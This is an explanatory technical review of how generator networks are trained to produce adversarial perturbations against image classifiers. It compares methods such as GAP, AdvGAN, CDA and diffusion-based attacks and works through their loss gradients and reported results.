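# Generative adversarial attacks on image classifiers: training objectives and the single-object assumption

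## What is a generative attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "bus". In a generative attack, an attacker trains a second neural network, the perturbation generator (or generator), to alter pictures slightly so that the classifier labels them wrongly. After training, the generator alters any new picture in a single pass. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, introduced the idea as a faster way to produce such pictures, each of which had previously required a separate calculation. They intended it for finding a trained classifier's weak points and producing extra training data at those points.

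### From pixels to labels

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so a further step converts them into probabilities.

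A single-label classifier, which names one class per image, uses softmax for this step. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For example, if a classifier with three classes produces logits of 3 for "dog", 1 for "ball" and −2 for "car", softmax turns these into 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 (rounded), and the classifier labels the image "dog".

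A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each class is present. It applies the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), to each logit on its own. The same three logits become 0.95, 0.73 and 0.12, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier reports a dog and a ball but no car.

This difference affects which logits an attacker has to change. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so raising the "ball" logit from 1 to 4 lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.27, even though the "dog" logit stays the same. Under the sigmoid, the probability of "dog" stays at 0.95 regardless of the "ball" logit, so an attacker who wants to hide the dog has to lower the "dog" logit.

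### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to a human. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which they altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, an early deep classifier, labelled them all as ostriches.

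Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a given label. In most later work, researchers instead fix a maximum size for the change and search for the most damaging change within that limit. The limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), usually applies to each pixel value separately. Researchers studying generators mostly set it at 10 or 16 on the scale of 0 to 255.

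If a pixel has a red value of 120, a green value of 200 and a blue value of 64, a budget of 10 lets red range from 110 to 130, green from 190 to 210 and blue from 54 to 74. Each value can move by about 4% of the full scale in either direction. A value of 250 can fall to 240 but rise only to 255, because attacks clip their results to the valid range.

A shift of 4% can have a large effect because the attacker can apply it to every value at once, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With pixel values rescaled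 to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 10 becomes 0.039. Even if the average size of a weight is only 0.001, the total shifts by about 5.9, far more than the gap of 2 between "dog" and "ball" above. Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect on a linear model, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way.

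People may be able to see the change, although the literature often implies that they can't. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value by about one step on the 8-bit scale, a tenth or less of the budgets now in use. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) used budgets of 4 and 8 on small images and described the larger one as "aggressive, slightly perceptible". Budgets of 10 and 16 are small, but we can't assume that the changes they allow are invisible.

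### One calculation per picture, or one network for all

The older approach is the per-image attack. Its simplest form, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that increases the loss, and the method moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Stronger versions take many smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and bring the picture back within the budget whenever it leaves. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks, uses ten steps of 1.6 within a budget of 16 as its standard setting, and 300 steps when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through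 the classifier, and the whole process has to be repeated for each new picture.

A generator moves the optimisation from each individual picture into training. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP; Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) reported 0.28 milliseconds per picture, where a strong per-image attack took several minutes. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 pictures, against more than three hours for per-image optimisation. The one-step gradient method took 0.06 seconds for the same 1,000, so the generator's speed advantage is that large only over the slowest method.

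These figures also leave out training time. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) reports it for attacks on four classifiers that label images as either real photographs or AI-made. Training a generator took under 2.5 hours on average, and the trained generator then needed about 13 milliseconds per image, regardless of which classifier it was trained against. Two per-image attacks took between 0.37 and 15.8 seconds per image, depending mainly on how long the classifier's gradients took to compute.

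The number of pictures a generator must alter to make up for its training time is the training time divided by the time saved per picture. Against the classifier with the fastest gradients, training took about 47 minutes and the generator saved roughly a third of a second per picture compared with the faster per-image attack, so it made up the training time only after 7,956 pictures. Against the classifier with the slowest gradients, it could do so after 608. Training a generator to alter only a hundred pictures would therefore not save time.

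### The common training loop

Generator methods differ in their networks and losses, but most share the same training loop. The version below follows *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the CDA method.

1. Take a batch of clean pictures.
2. Run them through the generator, which returns an altered version of each, with no limit yet on the size of the change.
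3. Project each altered picture into the budget by cutting back every value that has moved too far.
4. Run the result through the surrogate classifier, a trained classifier that the attacker holds and keeps frozen.
5. Compute a loss from the surrogate's output that indicates how well the attack is working.
6. Trace the loss back through the surrogate to the generator, adjust the generator's weights alone, and start again with a new batch.

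If the clean value is 120 and the budget is 10, the projection in step 3 reduces a generator output of 180 to 130 and leaves an output of 125 unchanged. Baluja and Fischer set no hard limit and instead added a penalty for differences from the original image. Poursaeed and colleagues objected that the changes might become noticeable without a fixed bound.

Freezing the surrogate means its weights never change. Step 6 still requires its gradients to compute how a small change in the generator would alter the surrogate's output. The attacker can discard the surrogate once training ends.

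Most generative adversarial attacks train only the generator, although the word "adversarial" easily suggests a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Naseer and colleagues also use the word "discriminator", but for a classifier with fixed weights.

The main exception is AdvGAN, by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps the frozen classifier and adds a true discriminator that trains alongside the generator to make the altered pictures look natural. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN's attack success rate was 98.3% with the discriminator and 91.1% without it, but Poursaeed and colleagues found that a similar combination made their results worse.

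### What the attacker knows and wants

The victim classifier is the one the attacker ultimately wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's parameters and can use the victim itself as the surrogate. Black-box attackers lack those parameters, so some send the victim trial pictures and learn from its outputs. Others send no queries. They build the altered pictures on a surrogate and rely on transfer, the tendency of a change that fools one network to fool another. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Akrm and Gomaa, 2025) describes this setting. Attacks that use a generator can fall between white-box and black-box. Xiao and colleagues call their main setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim's parameters during training but not afterwards.

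Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer in 2013. Digits altered so that one small network always got them wrong caused a 20.3% error rate in a second network of a different size, while stronger random noise caused no errors. But attacks often fail to transfer. Wang and colleagues ran the ten-step gradient attack on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and fooled it on 99.6% of pictures. The same pictures fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, from the newer transformer family, 7.5% of the time.

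Taking more steps against the surrogate can even make an attack work less well on other networks. The one-step method fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of pictures, but it reached 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on ViT. The extra steps seem to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share. A generator trained against a single surrogate runs the same risk, and much of the work on training objectives is an attempt to avoid it.

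An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must output a label the attacker chose beforehand, as with the ostriches. Targeted attacks are usually much harder to transfer.

### Three ways to count success

Researchers report the results of untargeted attacks in three ways. The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes. The attack success rate is the share of altered pictures that receive a wrong label. Accuracy under attack is the share of altered pictures that still receive the correct label. For a targeted attack, only the chosen label counts as a success. An example with five invented pictures shows that these numbers differ.

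| True label | Prediction before | Prediction after | Changed? | Wrong after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | dog | yes | yes |
| car | car | bus | yes | yes |
| bird | bird | bird | no | no |
| bus | truck | truck | no | yes |
| horse | cow | dog | yes | yes |

The attack changes three of the five predictions, so the fooling rate is 60%. Four predictions are wrong afterwards, so the attack success rate is 80%, and one is still correct, so the accuracy under attack is 20%. The bus counts toward the attack success rate although the attack had no effect on its prediction, and the horse counts toward the fooling rate although the attack only changed one wrong label to another.

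The two rates differ because of pictures that the classifier already got wrong. Without the bus and the horse, two of the remaining three pictures are both changed and wrong, so the fooling rate and the attack success rate are both 67%. For this reason, some evaluations use only pictures that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. On any fixed set of pictures, the attack success rate and the accuracy under attack add up to 100%, but the fooling rate and the accuracy under attack need not. In one test by Naseer and colleagues on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, the fooling rate was 47.1% and the accuracy 46.7%.

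Even within one paper, the measure of success can change. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) reports fooling rates for attacks on classifiers of everyday photographs, but reports the classifier's accuracy for attacks on specialised classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. A stronger attack produces a higher fooling rate but a lower accuracy. A fooling rate also needs a baseline. Naseer and colleagues found that random noise within a budget of 10 changed 23.6% of VGG-19's predictions, so a fooling rate of 30% at that budget is a much weaker result than it sounds.

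## How is the perturbation network built and trained?

The early methods share a training loop, so the error signal reaches the generator the same way in each. They differ in what the generator receives as input and in how they keep its output close to the original image, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer trained their generators, which they called Adversarial Transformation Networks, to minimize a two-part loss. The first part measures the distance between the altered picture and the original. The second measures the distance between the classifier's output on the altered picture and the output the attacker wants. A weight, β, multiplies the first part, so raising β puts more emphasis on keeping the picture close to the original and less on changing the classifier's output.

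Baluja and Fischer set the desired output by taking the classifier's probabilities for the clean picture, raising the target class to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescaling the list to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the classifier gave "dog" 0.88, "ball" 0.12 and "car" 0.01. With "car" as the target, its value becomes 1.32, and rescaling gives 0.57 for "car", 0.38 for "dog" and 0.05 for "ball". The other classes keep their order, so the generator has less to change than if it had to push the target to 100% and all the others to zero. The training pictures need no labels, because the desired output comes from the classifier.

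Each target class needs its own generator, so Baluja and Fischer trained ten, one for each handwritten digit. With one of their architectures, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the share of digits that received the target label from 69.1% to 95.9%, but also made the digits less faithful to the originals. Because the method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, its success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much the images changed.

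They also attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of their generators redrew the whole picture, producing the target label in 56.6% to 92.1% of cases, depending on the architecture and the target. Others produced only a change to add to the picture. These succeeded in 43.2% to 85.6% of cases for three of the four targets, but almost never for the fourth, "volcano". They had also learned to mostly ignore their input. A generator targeting "soccer ball" put roughly the same piece of a soccer ball in the corner of every photograph.

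The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. A generator trained against one classifier made it output the target label on 82.5% of digits, but the rate on four other classifiers was only 7.7% to 28.9%. One of those four differed from the original only in its random starting weights, yet the rate on it was 15.7%. The generator had evidently adapted to one particular network. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates on the two classifiers left out of training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

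### GAP: one pattern for every picture, or one for each

Poursaeed and colleagues had their generator output only the perturbation because this gave them better control over its size. They tried two architectures from earlier work on translating one kind of image into another. A U-Net shrinks its input to a compact summary and then expands it, with direct links that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. A ResNet generator also shrinks and expands its input, with a stack of residual blocks in between, each of which adds a correction to what it receives. The ResNet generator did better in most of their experiments.

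The same generator network can produce two kinds of perturbation. For a universal perturbation, the generator receives a fixed grid of random noise instead of an image and outputs a single pattern, which the attacker adds to every image. Training adjusts the generator until that pattern fools the classifier as often as possible. The attacker can then keep the pattern and discard the generator. For an image-dependent perturbation, the generator receives each image and produces a different perturbation for it.

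If the largest change in the generator's output exceeds the budget, GAP scales down the whole output until that change fits. Suppose the budget is 10 and the generator outputs changes of 40 and 8 to two pixel values. Scaling turns them into 10 and 2, whereas the clipping used in CDA would leave 10 and 8. Scaling preserves the pattern's proportions, but one extreme value weakens the change everywhere else.

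Universal perturbations already existed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had built them in 2016 with an iterative method that goes through a set of pictures, computes a perturbation for each and gradually adds these up. Poursaeed and colleagues compared fooling rates on ImageNet:

| Limit on the change | Classifier | GAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per pixel value | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
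| 10 per pixel value | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| Total length 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| Total length 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| Total length 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |

The "total length" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 2,000 corresponds to a typical change of about 5 per color value, but the generator can concentrate the change in part of the picture. Against VGG-16, it produced a bird-like shape in the top left. GAP was better in four of these five comparisons and clearly worse in the fifth, on ResNet-152. These results were strong in 2017, but they provide little evidence of how GAP compares with current methods.

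Making the perturbation depend on the image did not always raise the fooling rate. At a budget of 10, the image-dependent generator fooled VGG-19 more often than the universal pattern did (84.1% against 80.1%) but VGG-16 less often (80.8% against 83.7%). The image-dependent generator has more information, so its lower rate on VGG-16 probably reflects how its training went. Image dependence made a much larger difference in targeted attacks. Across ten target classes, Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, gave the chosen label on 52.0% of images with a universal pattern and on 89.1% with an image-dependent one.

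Poursaeed and colleagues also trained against several surrogates by adding up their losses, giving more weight to surrogates that are harder to fool. A universal pattern trained on both VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled ResNet-152 on 54.1% of pictures, compared with 52.2% and 49.0% for patterns trained on only one of them. Baluja and Fischer found a much larger gain, but their three digit classifiers had different layers, whereas VGG-16 and VGG-19 are so similar that the second probably adds little.

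### AdvGAN: a discriminator and a copy of the victim

The loss in AdvGAN has three parts. The first falls when the generator fools the classifier, as in the other methods. The second falls when the discriminator classifies an altered picture as clean. The third is a hinge penalty, which is zero while the total length of the change stays below a chosen bound and grows once the change exceeds it. Baluja and Fischer's penalty instead applies to changes of any size.

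Xiao and colleagues measured how much the discriminator and the hinge contribute on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With the hinge in the loss, the attack success rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 98.3% with it, as given earlier. When they removed the discriminator and replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on size, much as in Baluja and Fischer's loss, the rate was 86.2%. All three versions had to keep each change within 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

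Online workers also judged whether the pictures looked natural. Shown 100 pairs of photographs, they picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. However, the budget in this test was only 0.01, or about 2.6 on the scale of 0 to 255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes that small are hard to see with or without a discriminator, and the study had no comparison group without one.

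For black-box attacks, Xiao and colleagues replaced the victim with a copy that they trained to reproduce its outputs, a technique called distillation. In static distillation, the attacker trains the copy once, on clean pictures, and then trains the generator against it. The problem is that a copy can agree with the victim on clean pictures and still respond differently to altered ones. In dynamic distillation, the attacker therefore alternates between two steps:

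1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
2. Send the newly altered pictures to the victim and train the copy on its answers, together with the clean pictures.

| Victim | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

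The table gives attack success rates. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Static distillation worked well only against model C, which had the same architecture as the copy. Dynamic distillation removed most of this dependence on matching architectures, but the attacker must be able to query the victim throughout training. The generator needs no queries after training.

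### Does a discriminator help?

A discriminator helped Xiao and colleagues, but Poursaeed and colleagues called their results with one "sub-optimal". They gave no figures, so we cannot tell how large the effect was.

The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Pictures and budget.** The AdvGAN comparison used small grey digits and a budget of 0.3, which is about 77 on the scale of 0 to 255. GAP altered ImageNet photographs, mostly within a budget of 10.
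- **Input.** AdvGAN's generator receives the picture. Poursaeed and colleagues made their remark while describing universal perturbations, where the generator receives only noise and cannot adapt its change to what each picture shows.
- **Control of size.** GAP scales every output to fit the budget. AdvGAN's loss relies on the hinge, which discourages large changes but does not rule them out.
- **Goal.** AdvGAN's generator had to produce a chosen label, while much of GAP's work was untargeted.

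The budget seems the most likely explanation. A change of 77 can visibly distort a digit, so the discriminator has something to correct. At a budget of 10, the altered photograph is already close to the original, so the discriminator's loss may mainly compete with the fooling loss. This is a guess, because Xiao and colleagues did not repeat their small-budget attack on photographs without the discriminator, and Poursaeed and colleagues reported no results on digits. It is also unclear why a discriminator would raise the success rate at all, since it provides no information about the classifier. It may have made training more stable.

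Most later generator methods omit the discriminator and change the fooling loss. Wang and colleagues found that how well these attacks transfer varies with the generator's training objective.

### PAR-AdvGAN: several passes through the generator

Some researchers have kept the discriminator. In *PAR-AdvGAN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) aimed to improve AdvGAN's images by running them through the generator again, just as per-image attacks repeat their steps. This fails with the original AdvGAN because the generator treats its own output as a new image, so the changes accumulate.

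The PAR-AdvGAN generator takes two images, the current altered version and the clean original, and produces a small further change. The method adds this change to the altered image, clips the result to the valid range and feeds it back into the generator. Training combines the fooling loss and the discriminator's loss with a penalty on the size of each step and another on the total distance from the original. Because the generator runs repeatedly, PAR-AdvGAN is not strictly a one-pass method, but it needs no gradients after training.

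PAR-AdvGAN's attacks usually transferred better than AdvGAN's. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and fairly small changes to the image, PAR-AdvGAN's average attack success rate on seven other classifiers was 55.6%, against 31.0% for AdvGAN. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, PAR-AdvGAN did better for smaller changes, but for the largest ones AdvGAN reached 73.7% and PAR-AdvGAN 57.2%.

The advantage over AdvGAN in this comparison is probably real, but its size is uncertain because AdvGAN's figures are erratic. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AdvGAN's average fell from 27.7% to 17.3% as the changes grew larger, which suggests some of its training runs went badly. With a ViT surrogate, one set of AdvGAN's results matches another attack's on all eight victims, which looks like a copying error. Zhang and colleagues also matched the methods by the measured size of the change rather than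 by a common budget.

The speed figures are more consistent. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PAR-AdvGAN altered 335.5 pictures per second, compared with 176.5 for the one-step gradient method and 5.5 for the slowest multi-step attack. On the larger Inception-ResNet-v2, the one-step method slowed to 76.1 pictures per second, while PAR-AdvGAN still altered 332.8. Unlike a trained generator, a gradient attack has to run the classifier for every picture.

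### Attacks that use diffusion models

Many recent attacks use a diffusion model, which creates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, works on a latent, a compressed code of the picture. An encoder turns the picture into a latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into a picture. Altering the latent produces smoother changes than altering the pixels directly, because the decoder has learned to produce natural-looking pictures.

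Papers often call these attacks "generative", but most of them search inside a pretrained diffusion model for a suitable change to each image instead of training a perturbation generator. In terms of computation, they are per-image attacks.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. It encodes the picture and adjusts the latent in 150 steps. At each step, it decodes the latent and computes the surrogate's loss on several randomly resized and cropped versions of the decoded picture. This took 38.1 seconds per picture. DiffAttack, an earlier method that also runs the diffusion process, took 68.4 seconds on the same hardware, and a fast pixel-level attack called GI-FGSM took 0.53.

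LTA transfers very well, but its budget of 16 is only a penalty in the loss, and the results suggest that it has little effect. The average attack success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when the budget was changed from 4 to 32. Shaar and colleagues report picture quality as PSNR, which falls as two pictures become more different. If no pixel value moves by more than 16, the PSNR cannot drop below about 24.0, yet LTA's pictures averaged 22.3 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so many of them must have exceeded the budget. In a small study with eight participants, people took 19.0% of LTA's pictures for unmodified originals, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for clean pictures.

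*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no surrogate. The attack partly turns the picture into noise, then removes the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, it tries small changes to the latent and uses the victim's output probabilities to find those that help. It makes at most 120 queries at each of these six points, or up to 720 per picture. The attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven victims to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer-based diffusion attack. Steering the noise removal towards the victim's second most likely class lowered accuracy further, to 6.1%, with only five more queries, but worsened picture quality. Because the attack doesn't limit how far pixel values may move, these figures are not comparable with those of generators that keep to a budget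 of 10 or 16.

Other work tries to speed up the search. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also uses a ready-made diffusion model, but needs only 3 to 20 sampling steps and reports a tenfold speed-up over earlier diffusion attacks. According to *IDATA* (2026), the memory used by existing diffusion attacks grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps they perturb, which makes large images difficult to attack.

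A few methods train a diffusion model for the attack. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called JAD. Li and colleagues first ran per-image attacks on VGG-16 and a ViT, then trained the diffusion model on the resulting pairs of clean and altered pictures. They also steered it towards the parts of the picture that both classifiers rely on. In the more common training loop, the generator instead learns from a frozen surrogate's gradients.

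JAD combines a trained generator with a short search. Sampling from the model takes 50 steps, far fewer than the 2,000 of CDMA, an earlier method of the same kind. The attack also tests candidate changes for each picture, querying the victim until the label is wrong or the limit of 1,000 queries is reached. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it needed only 1 to 17 queries on average, depending on the victim. Li and colleagues' description of JAD as producing its result in "a single forward pass" is therefore misleading.

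### What each picture costs

| Method | Trained for the attack | Work per picture | Reported cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, by Poursaeed and colleagues | Generator | One pass | 0.28 milliseconds |
| PAR-AdvGAN, by Zhang and colleagues | Generator and discriminator | Several passes | About 3 milliseconds |
| JAD, by Li and colleagues | Diffusion model | Sampling and a short search | 1 to 17 queries on average |
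| LTA, by Shaar and colleagues | Nothing | 150 optimisation steps | 38.1 seconds |
| Latent search, by Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Search around five denoising steps | Up to 720 queries |

The times come from different graphics cards, so only large differences are meaningful. The times for PAR-AdvGAN and LTA differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which no difference in hardware would explain.

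Training times are harder to compare because few papers report them in hours. Baluja and Fischer wrote that their ImageNet generators trained in hours, while the classifier they attacked had taken weeks. Zhang and colleagues give only the number of passes through the training data, 60. Li and colleagues estimate that CDMA would need about 798,000 days of training on ImageNet, but they base this on needing 100 million passes through the data, a figure that is hard to believe.

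Awad, Elhady and colleagues needed slightly less than 2.5 hours on average to train a generator. In 2.5 hours, LTA could alter about 236 pictures and GI-FGSM about 17,000. An attacker with a few hundred pictures may therefore save time by training a generator instead of using LTA to search inside a diffusion model. Compared with a fast pixel-level attack such as GI-FGSM, a generator is worth training only for much larger collections, or when each picture must be ready within milliseconds.

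## How do cross-entropy objectives train the generator?

The attacker chooses which loss to compute from the surrogate's output, and GAP and CDA both use a form of cross-entropy. The attacker trains the generator to increase this loss, which developers minimise when they train a classifier. The two methods put cross-entropy into different formulas, and the formula determines which images in a batch most influence the generator's weights.

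### The plain objective

The cross-entropy for one image is H = −log p, where p is the probability the surrogate assigns to a reference class and log is the natural logarithm. H is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. GAP uses the image's true label as the reference class. CDA can use the surrogate's top prediction for the clean image, so it can train on unlabeled images.

The error signal reaches the generator through the logits. Let b₀ be the reference class's logit on the altered picture and bₖ the logit of any class k. Softmax gives p = e^(b₀) / Σ e^(bₖ), with the sum running over all classes, so

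H = −b₀ + log Σ e^(bₖ).

The cross-entropy for the reference class is H = −b₀ + log Σᵢ e^(bᵢ), where b₀ is that class's logit and p is its predicted probability. The derivative of H with respect to b₀ is p − 1. The first term contributes −1, and the second contributes p because e^(b₀) makes up a share p of the sum. For any other class, only the second term changes, so the derivative is that class's probability. To increase H, the generator therefore has to lower the reference logit relative to the others.

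Suppose a surrogate with three classes produces logits of 8, 2 and 1 for a clean picture, and the first class is correct. The probability p of the correct class is then 0.997, and the gradient on the first logit is only 0.003 in size. Most gradients are this small when training starts, because a good classifier labels most clean pictures correctly and confidently. The plain objective therefore gives almost no gradient for pictures the attack still has to fool, and a nearly full-sized gradient for those it has already fooled.

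In practice, the generator gets a usable gradient from the first batch. Its untrained output is an arbitrary pattern, but even random noise within the perturbation budget changes the classifier's predictions on some images, and those images supply the gradient.

### GAP's two losses

Poursaeed and colleagues trained GAP to minimise −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the reference class. By the chain rule, the gradient of log H is the gradient of H divided by H, so its magnitude with respect to the reference logit is (1 − p)/H, where p is the classifier's probability for the reference class.

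When p is close to 1, H is almost equal to 1 − p, so the ratio is close to 1. In the example, 1 − p and H are both about 0.00338, and their ratio is 0.998. As p falls towards 0, 1 − p approaches 1 while H keeps growing, so the ratio shrinks. The logarithm therefore moves the strong gradient from pictures that already fool the classifier to those that do not.

This holds if the attacker takes the logarithm for each picture separately. Averaging H over the batch before taking the logarithm divides every picture's gradient by the same number, so the pictures' relative weights stay the same as under the plain objective.

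The second GAP loss uses the class that the surrogate considers least likely on the clean picture. The generator minimises log H for that class, which pulls the picture towards it. Here the logarithm has the opposite effect, giving the most weight to pictures that have already reached the goal. In the example, the third class starts with a probability of 0.0009, so H is 7.0 and the gradient on its logit is 0.14. The gradient approaches 1 only when the class's probability is close to 1. The loss also continues to affect pictures that already count as successes in an untargeted attack. If the altered logits are 1, 8 and 2, the surrogate is wrong, but the loss still pushes the second logit down and the third up.

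Poursaeed and colleagues called the results of the two losses "competitive" with each other. For the Inception classifier, they got the best results from a third loss, computed directly on the logits. Losses of this type typically reduce the gap between the reference logit and the largest other logit. Their gradient on the reference logit has size 1 until the gap reaches a chosen margin, then drops to zero.

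### The relativistic loss of CDA

Naseer and colleagues, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, objected that the plain objective ignores how the surrogate responds to the clean picture. They took an idea from work on GANs and applied cross-entropy to the difference between the two sets of logits. If a stands for the clean logits, the loss is −log q, where

q = e^(b₀ − a₀) / Σ e^(bₖ − aₖ).

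The derivation is the same as before with q in place of p, so the gradient on the reference logit has size 1 − q. When the altered image produces the same logits as the clean one, the differences are all zero and q is 1 divided by the number of classes. The gradient's size therefore starts at 0.667 with three classes and 0.999 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, however confident the surrogate is.

If the altered logits are 5, 4 and 1, their differences from the clean logits are −3, 2 and 0, and the exponentials of those differences are 0.05, 7.39 and 1. Dividing the first exponential by the sum of all three gives a q of 0.006 and a gradient of 0.994, although the surrogate still labels the picture correctly. The table compares the three losses on the same picture.

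| Altered logits | Surrogate's label | Plain | GAP (−log H) | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 (unchanged) | correct | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.667 |
| 5, 4, 1 | correct | 0.279 | 0.853 | 0.994 |
| 1, 8, 2 | wrong | 0.999 | 0.143 | 1.000 |

The losses also differ in how they treat the remaining classes. At the start, the plain objective raises the second class 2.7 times as strongly as the third, because it is that much more probable, while the relativistic loss raises both equally. Under the relativistic loss, q for any class is proportional to its probability on the altered picture divided by its probability on the clean one, so this loss most strongly raises the classes whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

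The published description of this loss is ambiguous. Naseer and colleagues describe the classifier's output as class probabilities between 0 and 1 when they define the method, but call it logits when they analyse the gradients. If the attacker subtracted probabilities, the gradient would have to pass back through the surrogate's softmax, whose output barely changes when the surrogate is confident. In the example, the starting gradient on the first logit would then be 0.003, the same as for the plain objective. Only the version with logits has the advantage that Naseer and colleagues describe.

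### Which pictures dominate a batch

The size of a gradient matters less than one might think from these numbers, because most attackers train generators with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If a loss made every gradient 300 times smaller, Adam would largely cancel the difference. It does not cancel differences in gradient size between pictures in the same batch, because it receives only the sum of their gradients.

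In a batch of two pictures, an untouched one might have logits (8, 2, 1) and one that already fools the surrogate might have logits (1, 8, 2). Under the plain objective, the fooling picture's gradient is about 300 times as large as the untouched picture's. Under GAP's loss, the untouched picture's gradient is 7 times as large as the fooling picture's. Under the relativistic loss, the fooling picture's gradient is 1.5 times as large as the untouched picture's. These ratios apply at the logits, and the surrogate's inner layers may change them before the gradients reach the generator.

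*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) describes a "winner-takes-all tendency" in universal perturbations. Because cross-entropy, H, has no upper limit, the perturbation that maximises it may cause very confident errors on some images and leave others correctly classified. Bringing a confidently classified image to an even tie between two classes raises H by at most 0.69, while widening the gap between the wrong and correct classes' logits by 1 on an already badly misclassified image raises H by about 1.

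To address this, they capped the loss at a fixed value. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) proposed the same cap in *Universal Adversarial Training* and tested it on Inception-v3 with five random subsets of training pictures. The attack worked better with a cap of 9 than with none. With that cap, a picture stops affecting training once the probability of its reference class drops below about 0.0001.

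Shafahi and colleagues also compared optimisers, using a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. Plain gradient steps reduced the classifier's accuracy to 42.6%. Gradient steps with momentum, Adam, and a method that uses only the gradient's sign all reduced it to between 13.1% and 13.8%. They optimised the perturbation directly, without a generator, but the result supports the view that a good optimiser can make up for weak gradients.

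*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) offers a third remedy. It trains a generator to produce universal patterns by maximising log(H + 1), where the added 1 keeps the logarithm from going negative. The gradient becomes (1 − p)/(1 + H), which is 0.003, 0.210 and 0.125 for the three rows of the table. Adding the 1 therefore removes the strong start that GAP's loss provides, leaving the gradient as weak as the plain objective's at the start and GAP's at the end.

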